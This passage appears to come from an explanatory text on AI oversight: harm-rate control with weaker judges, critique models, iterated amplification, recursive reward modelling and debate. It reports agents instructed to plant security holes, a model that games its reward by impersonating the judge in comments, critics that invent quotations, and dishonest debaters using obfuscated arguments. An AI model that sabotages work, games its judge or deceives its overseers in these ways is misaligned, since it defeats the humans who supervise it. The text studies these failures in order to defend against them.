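Overman and Bayati accept that some harmful actions will get past the judges and try to control how often this happens. At each decision, the agent proposes several actions and gives each a score U for usefulness. One of them is a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. Several weaker models, acting as judges, then score every action. The penalty Δ adds up how far each judge's score for an action differs from its score for the fallback, and the system takes the action with the highest value of

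U − λΔ

where λ is the level of caution. After each decision, the system learns the loss ℓ, which is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it did not, and adjusts its caution:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the rate of harm that the developer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions cancel the effect of one harmful action, so the rate of harm settles at one in 20.

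After n decisions, the guarantee is

average loss ≤ α + ((λ* − λ₀) / η + 1) / n

where λ₀ is the starting level of caution and λ* is the level at which the system always chooses the fallback. If λ* is 3 and λ₀ is 0, the limit is 8.7 per cent after 300 decisions and 5.4 per cent after 3,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary.

The proof assumes that the fallback never does harm, that the judges' scores for every other action differ at least slightly from those for the fallback, and that the system learns the true loss after each decision. Stopping all the robots in a factory is close to a safe fallback, but a defender under attack may have none, since doing nothing lets the intruder continue.

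Learning the true loss is the harder requirement, because someone has to recognise harm after it happens. Overman and Bayati show that random measurement errors matter less as decisions accumulate, but errors in one direction can add a permanent excess. If investigators find only half of the harmful actions, a measured rate of 5 per cent means a true rate of 10 per cent.

They tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each problem, an agent wrote a minimal, a medium and a thorough patch (a proposed change to the code), with the minimal patch as the fallback. Half the time, on average, they secretly told the agent to put a security hole in the thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model judged each patch, with four random files from the project for context.

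| Setting | Chosen patches with a planted hole | Problems solved | Solved by a random mix with as many holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets or below them. The last column gives the calculated result of choosing at random between minimal and thorough patches, in the proportion that produces the same share of holes. Across all six targets that Overman and Bayati report, their method solved only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points more than such a mix. The judges therefore contributed little, and most of the safety came from using the minimal patch. An advantage of the method is that nobody needs to know the rate of sabotage beforehand. When that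 rate jumped from 20 to 80 per cent partway through, the share of patches with holes stayed within about two points of the target.

In a text adventure game, setting a target of 10 per cent reduced ethical violations from 21.5 to 10.9 per cent of steps, while the average reward fell from 54 to 49. The model that played the game also decided, in separate calls, what counted as a violation, so the result covers only violations it recognised. In the software experiment, the researchers knew where the holes were because they had asked for them to be put there.

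Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to very rare catastrophes because it controls an average. With a target of 5 per cent, 15 out of 300 patches can have a security hole, and an intruder may need only one to get in.

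## Helping the judge with critiques and smaller questions

Developers learn too little from measuring results when the harm is rare, hidden or irreversible, so a person still has to judge the work itself. Other AI systems can help the judge by pointing out flaws she would have missed, or by answering small questions that together settle a large one. Researchers call such methods *scalable oversight* because they aim to keep human supervision accurate on tasks that people cannot judge unaided.

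### Testing help on questions with known answers

Researchers need to know the right answers to test whether the help works, but the methods are meant for tasks where nobody knows them. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching* to get around this problem. Researchers pick a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts check the answers only at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a chatbot without asking a doctor or opening a textbook.

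Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave the first demonstration in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. One set of questions came mostly from practice exams and often required specialist knowledge. The other was about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit per question so that nobody could read the whole story.

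| Percentage of correct answers | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people's pooled answers, without the model | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Four people's pooled answers, with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone, partly because they learned how to question it. Some asked about each possible answer separately and restarted the conversation each time, so that one reply would not influence the next. For the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and then looked it up.

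The help also made some people too confident. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54 to 80 per cent, while accuracy rose only from 57 to 75. When the pooled answer had the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, it was wrong about one time in five. Participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little to check them.

Each task had only five participants, and the researchers left out the best one from each group, who had beaten the model without help. Sandwiching requires people who do worse than the model, but excluding these two also removed the people least likely to benefit from its help. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Someone judging a defensive agent on a real network gets no such feedback.

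In his 2024 talk, Leike pointed out that sandwiching will stop working once no expert knows more than the model. He suggested adding a flaw to an answer. Even if nobody knows how good the original was, the altered version is almost certainly worse, so researchers can test whether a judge prefers the original. The difficulty is making the added flaws resemble the mistakes models really make.

### Models that write critiques

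A *critic* is a model that points out flaws in another model's output and leaves the verdict to the judge. A judge who might need hours to find a bug in a long program may need only a minute to confirm it once a critic has pointed to the line.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to find flaws in summaries, with or without eight critiques from a model. People with the critiques reported about 50 per cent more flaws, most of them minor. To check whether the critiques led people to make false complaints, the researchers had some writers plant a flaw that was hard to spot. People found the planted flaw 27 per cent of the time alone and 45 per cent of the time with critiques, so even with help they missed more than half. The writers accepted 71 per cent of the assisted complaints as valid and 73 per cent of the unassisted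 ones, so the critiques hardly increased the share of false complaints.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that critiques code. Contractors added subtle bugs to programs written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and then rated several critiques of the altered program. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had found it.

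CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than contractors did on their own, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. But CriticGPT reported imaginary bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques found about as many real problems as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms.

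False alarms are a problem when most of the work is sound, because they can outnumber the real warnings. Suppose 10 of 100 programs have a serious bug, and a critic flags 8 of these but also flags 30 good programs. Only 8 of its 38 warnings are real. A judge who believes them all will reject 30 good programs along with the 8 bad ones, and can avoid this only by checking each warning.

Longer critiques tend to include more real bugs and more false ones. OpenAI controlled the balance by generating 28 critiques of each program and choosing the one with the highest value of

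reward model's score + bonus × number of points in the critique

Suppose a critique with two points scores 5 and one with six points scores 3. If each point adds a bonus of 0.2, the totals are 5.4 and 4.2, so the short critique ranks higher. If the bonus is 0.8, the totals are 6.6 and 7.8, so the long one ranks higher. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training, because finding out would have meant collecting all the human judgements again for each setting.

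They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating only 6 per cent of the time. Some of this difference may be due to selection, because the 24 per cent figure covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

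For training, the important question is whether critiques make the judge's verdicts more accurate. People in the OpenAI experiment where they looked for faulty code without running it did better on average with a critic, but Leike said the difference was small enough to be chance. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training on verdicts made with a critic's help produces a better model. They warn that critics could add new, consistent biases while removing some human ones.

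Current models are much better programmers than those of 2024, so they should make better critics, but the programs they criticise are also more complicated. In the 2022 experiments, larger models wrote summaries whose flaws were harder to find, but their ability to critique their own summaries improved faster. Saunders and colleagues had no strong reason to expect this trend to continue, especially once developers train both writing and critiquing with reinforcement learning.

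### Flaws that a model detects but does not explain

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without producing a critique that shows why. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having a model write two answers and choosing between them in two ways. In one, the model rated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the answer with the lower rating. In the other, the model critiqued each answer, a person judged how serious each criticism was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious one. If the ratings lead to better choices than the critiques, the model has information about quality that its critiques leave out.

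On summaries, choosing by the model's ratings did give better answers than choosing by its critiques, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. The ratings also worked better on a logic puzzle, but the critiques worked better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. The gap on summaries may not consist entirely of flaws the model could have described. For example, the model may have based its ratings on a writing style that often accompanies poor work.

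The gap between the flaws a model detects and those its critiques describe limits how much a critic can help. If a model rates a network change as 90 per cent likely to be flawed but its critique mentions only a spelling mistake in a comment, the judge can't use the critique to verify the rating. If she rejects the change because of the rating, she is trusting the model instead of judging the change herself.

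### Iterated amplification

Critiques help with work that a person could judge if someone pointed her to the right place. For larger tasks, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed dividing the work into questions small enough for one person to answer. They considered managing the security of a large computer network, for example, to be beyond any one person, because nobody can make sense of all the observations.

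Their method, *iterated amplification*, works as follows:

1. A person receives a question and divides it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of an AI system answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The system learns to give that combined answer directly.
5. The person repeats the process with the improved system and harder questions.

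At first the system's answers are useless, so the person can answer only questions she could answer alone. Once the system has learned to answer those, she can use it to answer slightly harder ones. To save her time, a second model learns to imitate how she divides questions and combines answers, and generates most of the training data.

One of the paper's five test tasks is like a row of 64 lockers, each holding a card with the number of another locker. The task is to work out where someone ends up after following, say, eight cards from locker 5. The person can split this into two questions by asking where four cards lead from locker 5, and then where four more lead from there. A system that can answer questions about four cards therefore provides the answers for eight, and those make it possible to answer questions about sixteen.

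The system learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. For each task, it needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a program divided the questions in place of a person, and the researchers chose tasks that divide neatly. The experiment therefore shows that the training can work when a good division exists. It did not test whether people can find one for network security.

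### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a related method in which the helpers assist with judging. A developer first trains a simple agent with ordinary human feedback. That agent then helps the judge evaluate a more capable agent, which helps her evaluate a third, and so on. The helpers might summarise data, check facts or examine one aspect of the result. If an agent writes a fantasy novel, for example, one helper could summarise the plot and another could follow how the characters develop, so the judge would not have to read the whole book.

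In iterated amplification as tested in 2018, the system learns to reproduce the answer that the person and her helpers reached. In *recursive reward modelling*, the agent produces its own answer and learns from the score they give it. The agent can therefore find a solution that none of them would have thought of, but training also rewards it for any flaw they all miss. Leike, Krueger and colleagues regard their method as a version of iterated amplification that replaces imitation with a reward model.

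They add that the judge must check every aspect of the result, because the agent may do anything with an aspect she does not check. They suggest having one agent propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions.

### "Is this network change safe?"

Suppose an agent that manages a network proposes letting the machines in the user subnet connect to server 2, so that a new program can back up their files. A judge cannot tell at a glance whether this is safe, but she can ask smaller questions.

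| Question | What a helper provides | What the judge checks |
|---|---|---|
| Which connections does the change allow? | The old and new rules side by side | The lines that differ |
| Does the backup program need them? | The relevant page of its manual | One paragraph |
| Can anyone connect without a password? | A recording of an attempt to do so | Whether the attempt failed |
| Where could an intruder go from server 2? | A list of machines that accept logins from it | Each entry, against that machine's settings |
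| Can staff undo the change? | A trial on a copy of the network | Whether the old rules returned |

If all the answers are reassuring, she approves the change. Under iterated amplification, the system would learn to give her combined answer when someone asks whether a change is safe. Under recursive reward modelling, her verdict would become part of the reward for the agent that proposed the change.

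Now suppose that a change last month allowed server 2 to log in to the operational server. That change looked safe because no user's machine could reach server 2. The new change also looks safe if the judge considers only the connections it adds, but together the two changes give an intruder a path from a user's machine to the operational server. Of the five questions, only the fourth reveals this path. If she doesn't ask it, she can get correct answers to the other four and still reach the wrong conclusion.

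### Summarising whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) was the largest early test of these ideas with human judges. A program cut each novel into short sections, and a GPT-3 model summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of these summaries, usually 10 to 13 at a time, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. It also received earlier summaries from the same level, which gave it some idea of the story so far.

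People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of summaries from the model. For each comparison, they needed only the text the model had been given, either a section of the book or a set of summaries. A judgement from someone who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much.

The researchers then had people rate the finished book summaries on a numerical scale. The summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5 per cent of books. They usually included important events but often left out important details or did not reflect the broader context.

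The paper's summaries of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* illustrate both problems. The best summary from the model trained with reinforcement learning begins with his election in 2008 and leaves out his childhood, his marriage and his earlier career. The best one from a model trained only by imitation introduces a woman called Laura who has cancer, without explaining who she is or why she matters. A summary of one section might reasonably mention her, but someone who knew the whole book would probably explain her role or leave her out.

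Details also disappear as summaries are combined. Suppose a clue in chapter 2 explains the ending, and each summary has an 80 per cent chance of keeping it. After four levels of summaries, the clue survives only 41 per cent of the time. A judge who compares two summaries at the top level cannot notice the loss, because the clue is missing from everything she sees. However, she can trace a suspicious claim in the final summary back through the levels to the original text, which is an advantage over a summary written in one step.

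### Whether hard questions divide into easy ones

A novel is easy to divide into sections, but Wu and colleagues say it is an open question how many real tasks can be divided. In the warehouse, a judge who checks each robot's move separately approves both of the moves that together cause the jam. She also has to ask about pairs of robots, so she needs some idea of which pairs matter.

Dividing a question into smaller ones can also be circular. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, the question of how to solve climate change raises difficult economic questions, whose answers may depend on predictions about climate change.

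The methods assume that one person can answer each small question correctly, but Bowkis and colleagues object that some of these questions will still require judgement. For example, assessing whether a new AI system is safe might involve deciding how far the results of an experiment on a different model apply to it. Experts may disagree about this, and a wrong answer could undermine the whole assessment. Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing a question is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they think it is unclear how often this is true in safety research.

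### How small errors add up

Suppose a judge divides a question into five, and helpers divide each part into five twice more, which gives 125 small questions. If each answer is right 99 per cent of the time and the conclusion depends on all of them, the conclusion is right with probability

0.99¹²⁵ ≈ 0.28

Repetition can reduce this problem. If three helpers answer each question independently and the majority decides, the majority answer is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and the conclusion is right about 96 per cent of the time. The judge can also choose questions whose answers can be checked against one another. In the locker experiment, the program returned a question mark when the answers to the smaller questions were inconsistent.

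Accuracy in that experiment fell slightly each time the questions went one level deeper, because a correct answer required several correct answers from the level below. The loss stayed small in tasks with exact answers. Leike, Krueger and colleagues leave open whether one agent's mistakes would grow or shrink as it helped train the next.

### Helpers with the same blind spots

Asking three helpers greatly improves accuracy only if they make different mistakes. The same is true of a judge and her critic. Suppose a judge misses 50 of 100 flawed reports and a critic misses 20. If their mistakes are independent, about 10 flawed reports get past both. If the critic's 20 are all among the judge's 50, twice as many do.

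Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to share more mistakes than human researchers do, because many have the same weights, training data or training process. They argue for this but don't measure it. A developer could measure how often two models make the same mistakes by testing them on questions with known answers. If each model is wrong on 20 per cent of the questions and their mistakes are independent, both should be wrong on 4 per cent. If both are instead wrong on 12 per cent, the second model is wrong on 60 per cent of the questions that the first gets wrong, so it is a poor check on the first.

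The sandwiching experiment provides indirect evidence on whether sharing a helper makes people's mistakes more alike. On the exam questions, pooling four people's answers raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points without the model but only 2.6 with it, as one would expect if the model had led them into the same mistakes. On the stories, pooling added 1.4 points without the model and 9.2 with it. The experiment does not settle the question, because it had four people per task and the two results point in opposite directions.

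When the same model writes and critiques an answer, the critic has whatever knowledge went into the answer. Saunders and colleagues trained one model to do both for this reason. But a false belief behind the answer will probably also affect the critique. The investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face faced this problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of agents that included GPT-5.6 Sol.

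A critic that is a different model from the author is less likely to share the author's mistakes, but it may have its own hidden biases. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) adds that a more powerful model might exploit such a critic. A weaker critic may also fail to understand the work.

### Two reports with one shared assumption

Even when every smaller answer is as reliable as it claims to be, the judge can go wrong in combining them. Suppose a security team thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an intruder is on the network. A report finds no sign of one. Reports of this kind never raise a false alarm, but they miss a real intruder 20 per cent of the time. The chance that an intruder is present is now

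0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 16.7 per cent

A second report also finds nothing. If its mistakes are independent of the first report's, the chance that both would miss an intruder is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the chance that one is present falls to

0.5 × 0.04 / (0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 3.8 per cent

But suppose both reports rely on the server's log being complete, and miss an intruder only when the intruder has edited the log. The second report then misses every intruder that the first misses, so it adds no information. The chance of an intruder is still 16.7 per cent, more than four times what the team believes. With ten such reports, the team would put the chance at about one in ten million, but the true chance would still be 16.7 per cent.

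Bowkis and colleagues argue that ten research papers that each suggest a new AI system is safe provide much less reassurance than ten independent results if the papers all depend on the same theory of how such systems behave. Critics could find no fault in any single paper, because the mistake is in how someone combines them. They say that existing methods of scalable oversight, including recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification, have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers that are related like this.

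One remedy they mention is a Bayesian belief network, a diagram from safety engineering that can record which pieces of evidence depend on the same assumption. The security team could use one to avoid counting the log twice, and then look for evidence that does not depend on the log, such as traffic recorded by a separate device. This works only for shared assumptions that somebody has noticed. Another option is to have an AI system select a few key results, which leaves fewer connections to track, but the judge then has to trust its selection.

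## Debate between two AI systems before a human judge

A judge who cannot check a piece of work may be no better at checking a critic's complaints about it. Debate lets the other side answer the critic. A 2018 OpenAI paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei sets out the rules. Two systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge picks as the winner the one that gave the most true and useful information.

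Both debaters can be copies of one network that learns by playing against itself, as the best Go programs do. They may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. A reward model trained to predict the judge's decisions can replace her in most debates. After training, the system gives its answer without a debate. If the system acts on its environment, as a robot controller does, training needs one debate for each action.

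The proposal depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, honest debaters tend to beat dishonest ones and training favours honesty; otherwise, training favours the better liar. Irving, Christiano and Amodei say that only experiments can settle whether the premise holds in a particular setting.

### A debate about a robot schedule

Suppose a system proposes a schedule for the 20 warehouse robots, with a position for each robot at each of 1,000 steps. The judge cannot read all 20,000 entries. One debater, Alice, claims that the schedule is safe. The other, Bob, answers that robots 7 and 12 enter the narrow aisle from opposite ends and will meet at step 20. Alice replies that robot 12 pulls into a side bay at step 16 to let robot 7 pass. Bob objects that robot 3 is charging in that bay. Alice claims that robot 3 leaves the bay at step 14.

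The debaters now disagree only about where robot 3 is at step 16. The judge looks up that entry, finds robot 3 in the bay, and decides for Bob. She doesn't have to follow the other 17 robots, because Bob had a strong incentive to attack the weakest point in Alice's case, and Alice had a strong incentive to give her best reply.

The judge needs a schedule that neither debater can falsify, and she needs Bob to be competent. If Bob had overlooked the aisle, Alice would have won with an unsafe schedule.

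A debate like this follows a single line of argument, and a debater who switches arguments loses. This format suits a schedule with one decisive fault better than a question such as whether an intruder is on a network, where the answer depends on many weak pieces of evidence. One debater could summarise all the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary, but the paper leaves open whether this works in general.

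### What a limited judge could decide in theory

A method runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, n. When n is 50, a method that takes n² steps needs 2,500, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10¹⁵. *PSPACE* is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes who wins a game of Go under perfect play, if the rules limit the number of moves.

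Irving, Christiano and Amodei replace the judge with a polynomial-time procedure H, which outputs 1 for "yes". Alice tries to get a 1 and Bob tries to prevent it. On a question q, the answer is "yes" in each case if the following holds:

| Who speaks | Condition for "yes" |
|---|---|
| Nobody | H(q) = 1 |
| Alice | There is an x such that H(q, x) = 1 |
| Alice, then Bob | There is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1 |

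Here x is Alice's statement and y is Bob's reply. Alice wins only if there is a statement she can defend against every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", and by a textbook theorem, a polynomial number of turns is enough to decide any question in PSPACE. Without an opponent, the judge can decide only questions in the class NP, whose answers have a proof that the judge can check.

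Debate can let a judge settle a claim about a long process by checking a single step. Suppose one AI system, Alice, claims to know where every robot will be after 1,024 steps. She must also state their positions after 512 steps. If her final claim is false, at least one half of her account contains an error, and her opponent, Bob, chooses that half. Alice then states the positions at its midpoint, and the process repeats. After ten rounds they disagree about one step, and the judge checks only the robots' moves in that step.

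The theorem assumes that the debaters always find the best statement, regardless of the computation required, and that the judge carries out H without error. It does not prove that training will produce such debaters or that H is a good procedure for judging. If a judge always mistakes a quiet network for a safe one, ideal debaters would lead her to the answers that her flawed procedure favours.

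The robot example also works only if the schedule has no chance events. If robots can be delayed at random, Alice can choose delays that are each plausible but extremely unlikely together, and no single step will look wrong.

In his slides *Safety at OpenAI*, Irving (2019) guessed that debate achieves nothing or ends in disaster below some threshold of judging ability, but lets a judge above it supervise much stronger systems. He suspected that people are close to the threshold, but called the idea mostly an educated guess. A later theoretical paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), counts how many bits of a debate a judge has to inspect to reach the right answer, and finds that very few can be enough even for complex problems.

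### Six pixels

The only full experiment in the 2018 paper used small pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that had learned to recognise a digit from a few non-black pixels chosen at random. Two debaters saw the whole picture. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge then decided which of the two digits fitted the pixels better.

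| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar can change the lie | Debate, liar names one digit beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the honest debater got credit for a picture only if it beat all nine possible lies. OpenAI's explanation for the improvement is that a picture probably contains more pixels that convincingly support the truth than pixels that support a lie. Making the liar commit to one digit helped a great deal, because a liar who can change its answer only has to steer the judge away from the truth.

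The debaters were search programs that could test thousands of continuations against the judge before each move, so the experiment did not show that training produces good debaters. It also modelled only one obstacle to human judgement, a lack of facts. Each pixel gave the judge a fact that was guaranteed to be true and that it already knew how to use, whereas a person who lacks expertise can have all the facts and still not understand them. The researchers deliberately used greater knowledge as a stand-in for better reasoning, because in 2018 few systems could reason better than a person.

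### Debates about a text that the judge cannot read

Most early experiments with language kept this design. They used hard questions about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words, and each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong answer.

The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), writers argued for each answer and picked supporting quotations. Judges had 90 seconds with the story. The quotations made them more accurate, but the arguments had no clear effect. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments and gave judges five minutes per judgement. In the ordinary version, judges were right 74.8 per cent of the time without arguments or counter-arguments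 and 72.2 per cent of the time with both, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story entirely from the judges but let them question the debaters, who could show short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Most of the 19 participants were competitive student debaters. The study compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a similar design with language models as debaters.

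| Debaters | Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | about 50% (guessing) | 74% | 84% |
| Language models | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the debater and found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suggested that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving. Khan and colleagues got better results with later models, which they improved further by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one another model rated most persuasive. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. This is the best direct evidence for the premise about lying, because the advantage of arguing for the truth grew as the debaters became more skilful.

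However, the results depend partly on the verified quotations, which a liar could choose selectively but could not invent. In network defence, an intruder may have edited the log, so even a verified quotation from it can be false.

The reason the first experiments failed is less clear. Their judges could search the story themselves and could not question the writers, so the arguments had less to add. The length of the debate may matter little, although in theory much of the power of debate comes from further rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) notes that neither Khan and colleagues nor a later Google DeepMind team found judges more accurate after three rounds than after one.

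### Debates in which the judge has all the facts

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at DeepMind extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, using weaker language models in place of human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the adviser was assigned a side at random. This is a low standard, because such an adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. According to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge.

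*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when debate helps, using code and logic problems whose answers a program could check. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. It had no effect in two pairings of models, where the judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken and treated its objections as evidence in themselves. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit with less computation.

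Carro and colleagues ran the largest recent test with people. Their 507 participants judged claims about unfamiliar technologies, such as mirror life, after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. No text was hidden from the judges. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while the accuracy of people who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

The rise is statistically significant, but judges who abandoned their beliefs and guessed would also have improved. The researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the technology, and the debate group began below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With roughly 100 people in each condition, the final accuracy of 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than guessing. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, when judges voted in groups that gave more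 weight to confident members. Letting the groups discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

When language models acted as judges in the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. A developer therefore cannot assume that AI judges and people would respond to debate in the same way.

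*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests whether deliberate rhetorical tactics give one side an advantage before human judges, and its title states the conclusion. Cognitive biases are systematic errors, so debaters trained on the judges' verdicts could learn to exploit them.

### Training with debate

Most of these experiments measured whether debate helps a judge, but the proposal is about what a system learns from the judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested such learning in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model is the judge). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In one version, the judge read only the solution. In the other, a copy of the model first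 criticised the solution and was rewarded more the less the judge believed the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without the critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained them. The judge's reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500. This is a clear case of premise 4, with an AI judge in place of a person.

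With the critic, the judge stayed about as accurate as before and the model kept its gains. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic, 72.6 without it, and 77.3 when a program checked the answers. Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the last two. The researchers regard the stability as more important than the gain in best accuracy, because a developer who cannot check the answers would not know when to stop training.

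The critic did not become honest, though. When its arguments had no length limit, it won almost every time by writing long ones, which the judge found convincing. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solution was based on a misreading of the problem. Letting the first model reply improved the weakened judge's verdicts, which is some evidence that further rounds help a weak judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues believe that critics will exploit the judge unless the developer restricts them. They also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved accuracy but the critic increasingly exploited the judge. They think that experiment's easier problems and artificially weakened model may explain the difference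 in results.

The problems had definite answers, and the judge had some ability to solve them. On a question such as whether a network change is wise, a plausible falsehood may be much harder to expose.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A dishonest debater can also win without exploiting any weakness in the judge, by using an *obfuscated argument*. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines this as an argument containing a flaw that neither debater could find with any practical amount of computation.

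Suppose Alice claims that a robot's control program will never move the arm while the safety gate is open. The program reads 64 bits from its sensors, so there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. Alice divides the inputs into 1,000 groups and claims that each is safe, but one input makes the arm move with the gate open.

Bob has good reason to doubt Alice, because programs like this usually have a fault. But the rules require him to say which group is unsafe, and he doesn't know. If he guesses, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and he would still have to find the fault within that group. So Alice wins, even though she may not know where the fault is either, or whether there is one.

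Changing the rules to let Bob win by saying "there is probably a flaw somewhere" would be no better, because he could say the same about a sound argument. In his 2019 slides, Irving described a similar difficulty with black swans. Alice says that there are no black swans, because Bob would have found one if there were. Bob's failure to find one is good evidence only if he is an excellent searcher, and the judge may have no way to tell whether he is.

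Obfuscated arguments undermine the central premise of debate because they can make a lie easy to construct and practically impossible to refute. The complexity theorem does not rule them out, since it assumes ideal debaters that could search all the inputs.

### Prover–estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a remedy called *prover–estimator debate*. The prover, Alice, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. The estimator, Bob, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice can challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate then continues on that smaller claim.

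In the example, Bob could give each of the 1,000 groups a 99.9 per cent chance of being safe. If the groups are independent, the chance that all of them are safe is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so Alice has not established her claim, although Bob hasn't located a fault. To recover, she would have to show that he has underrated particular groups, and she cannot search them any better than he can. Hiding a flaw where nobody can find it therefore no longer wins.

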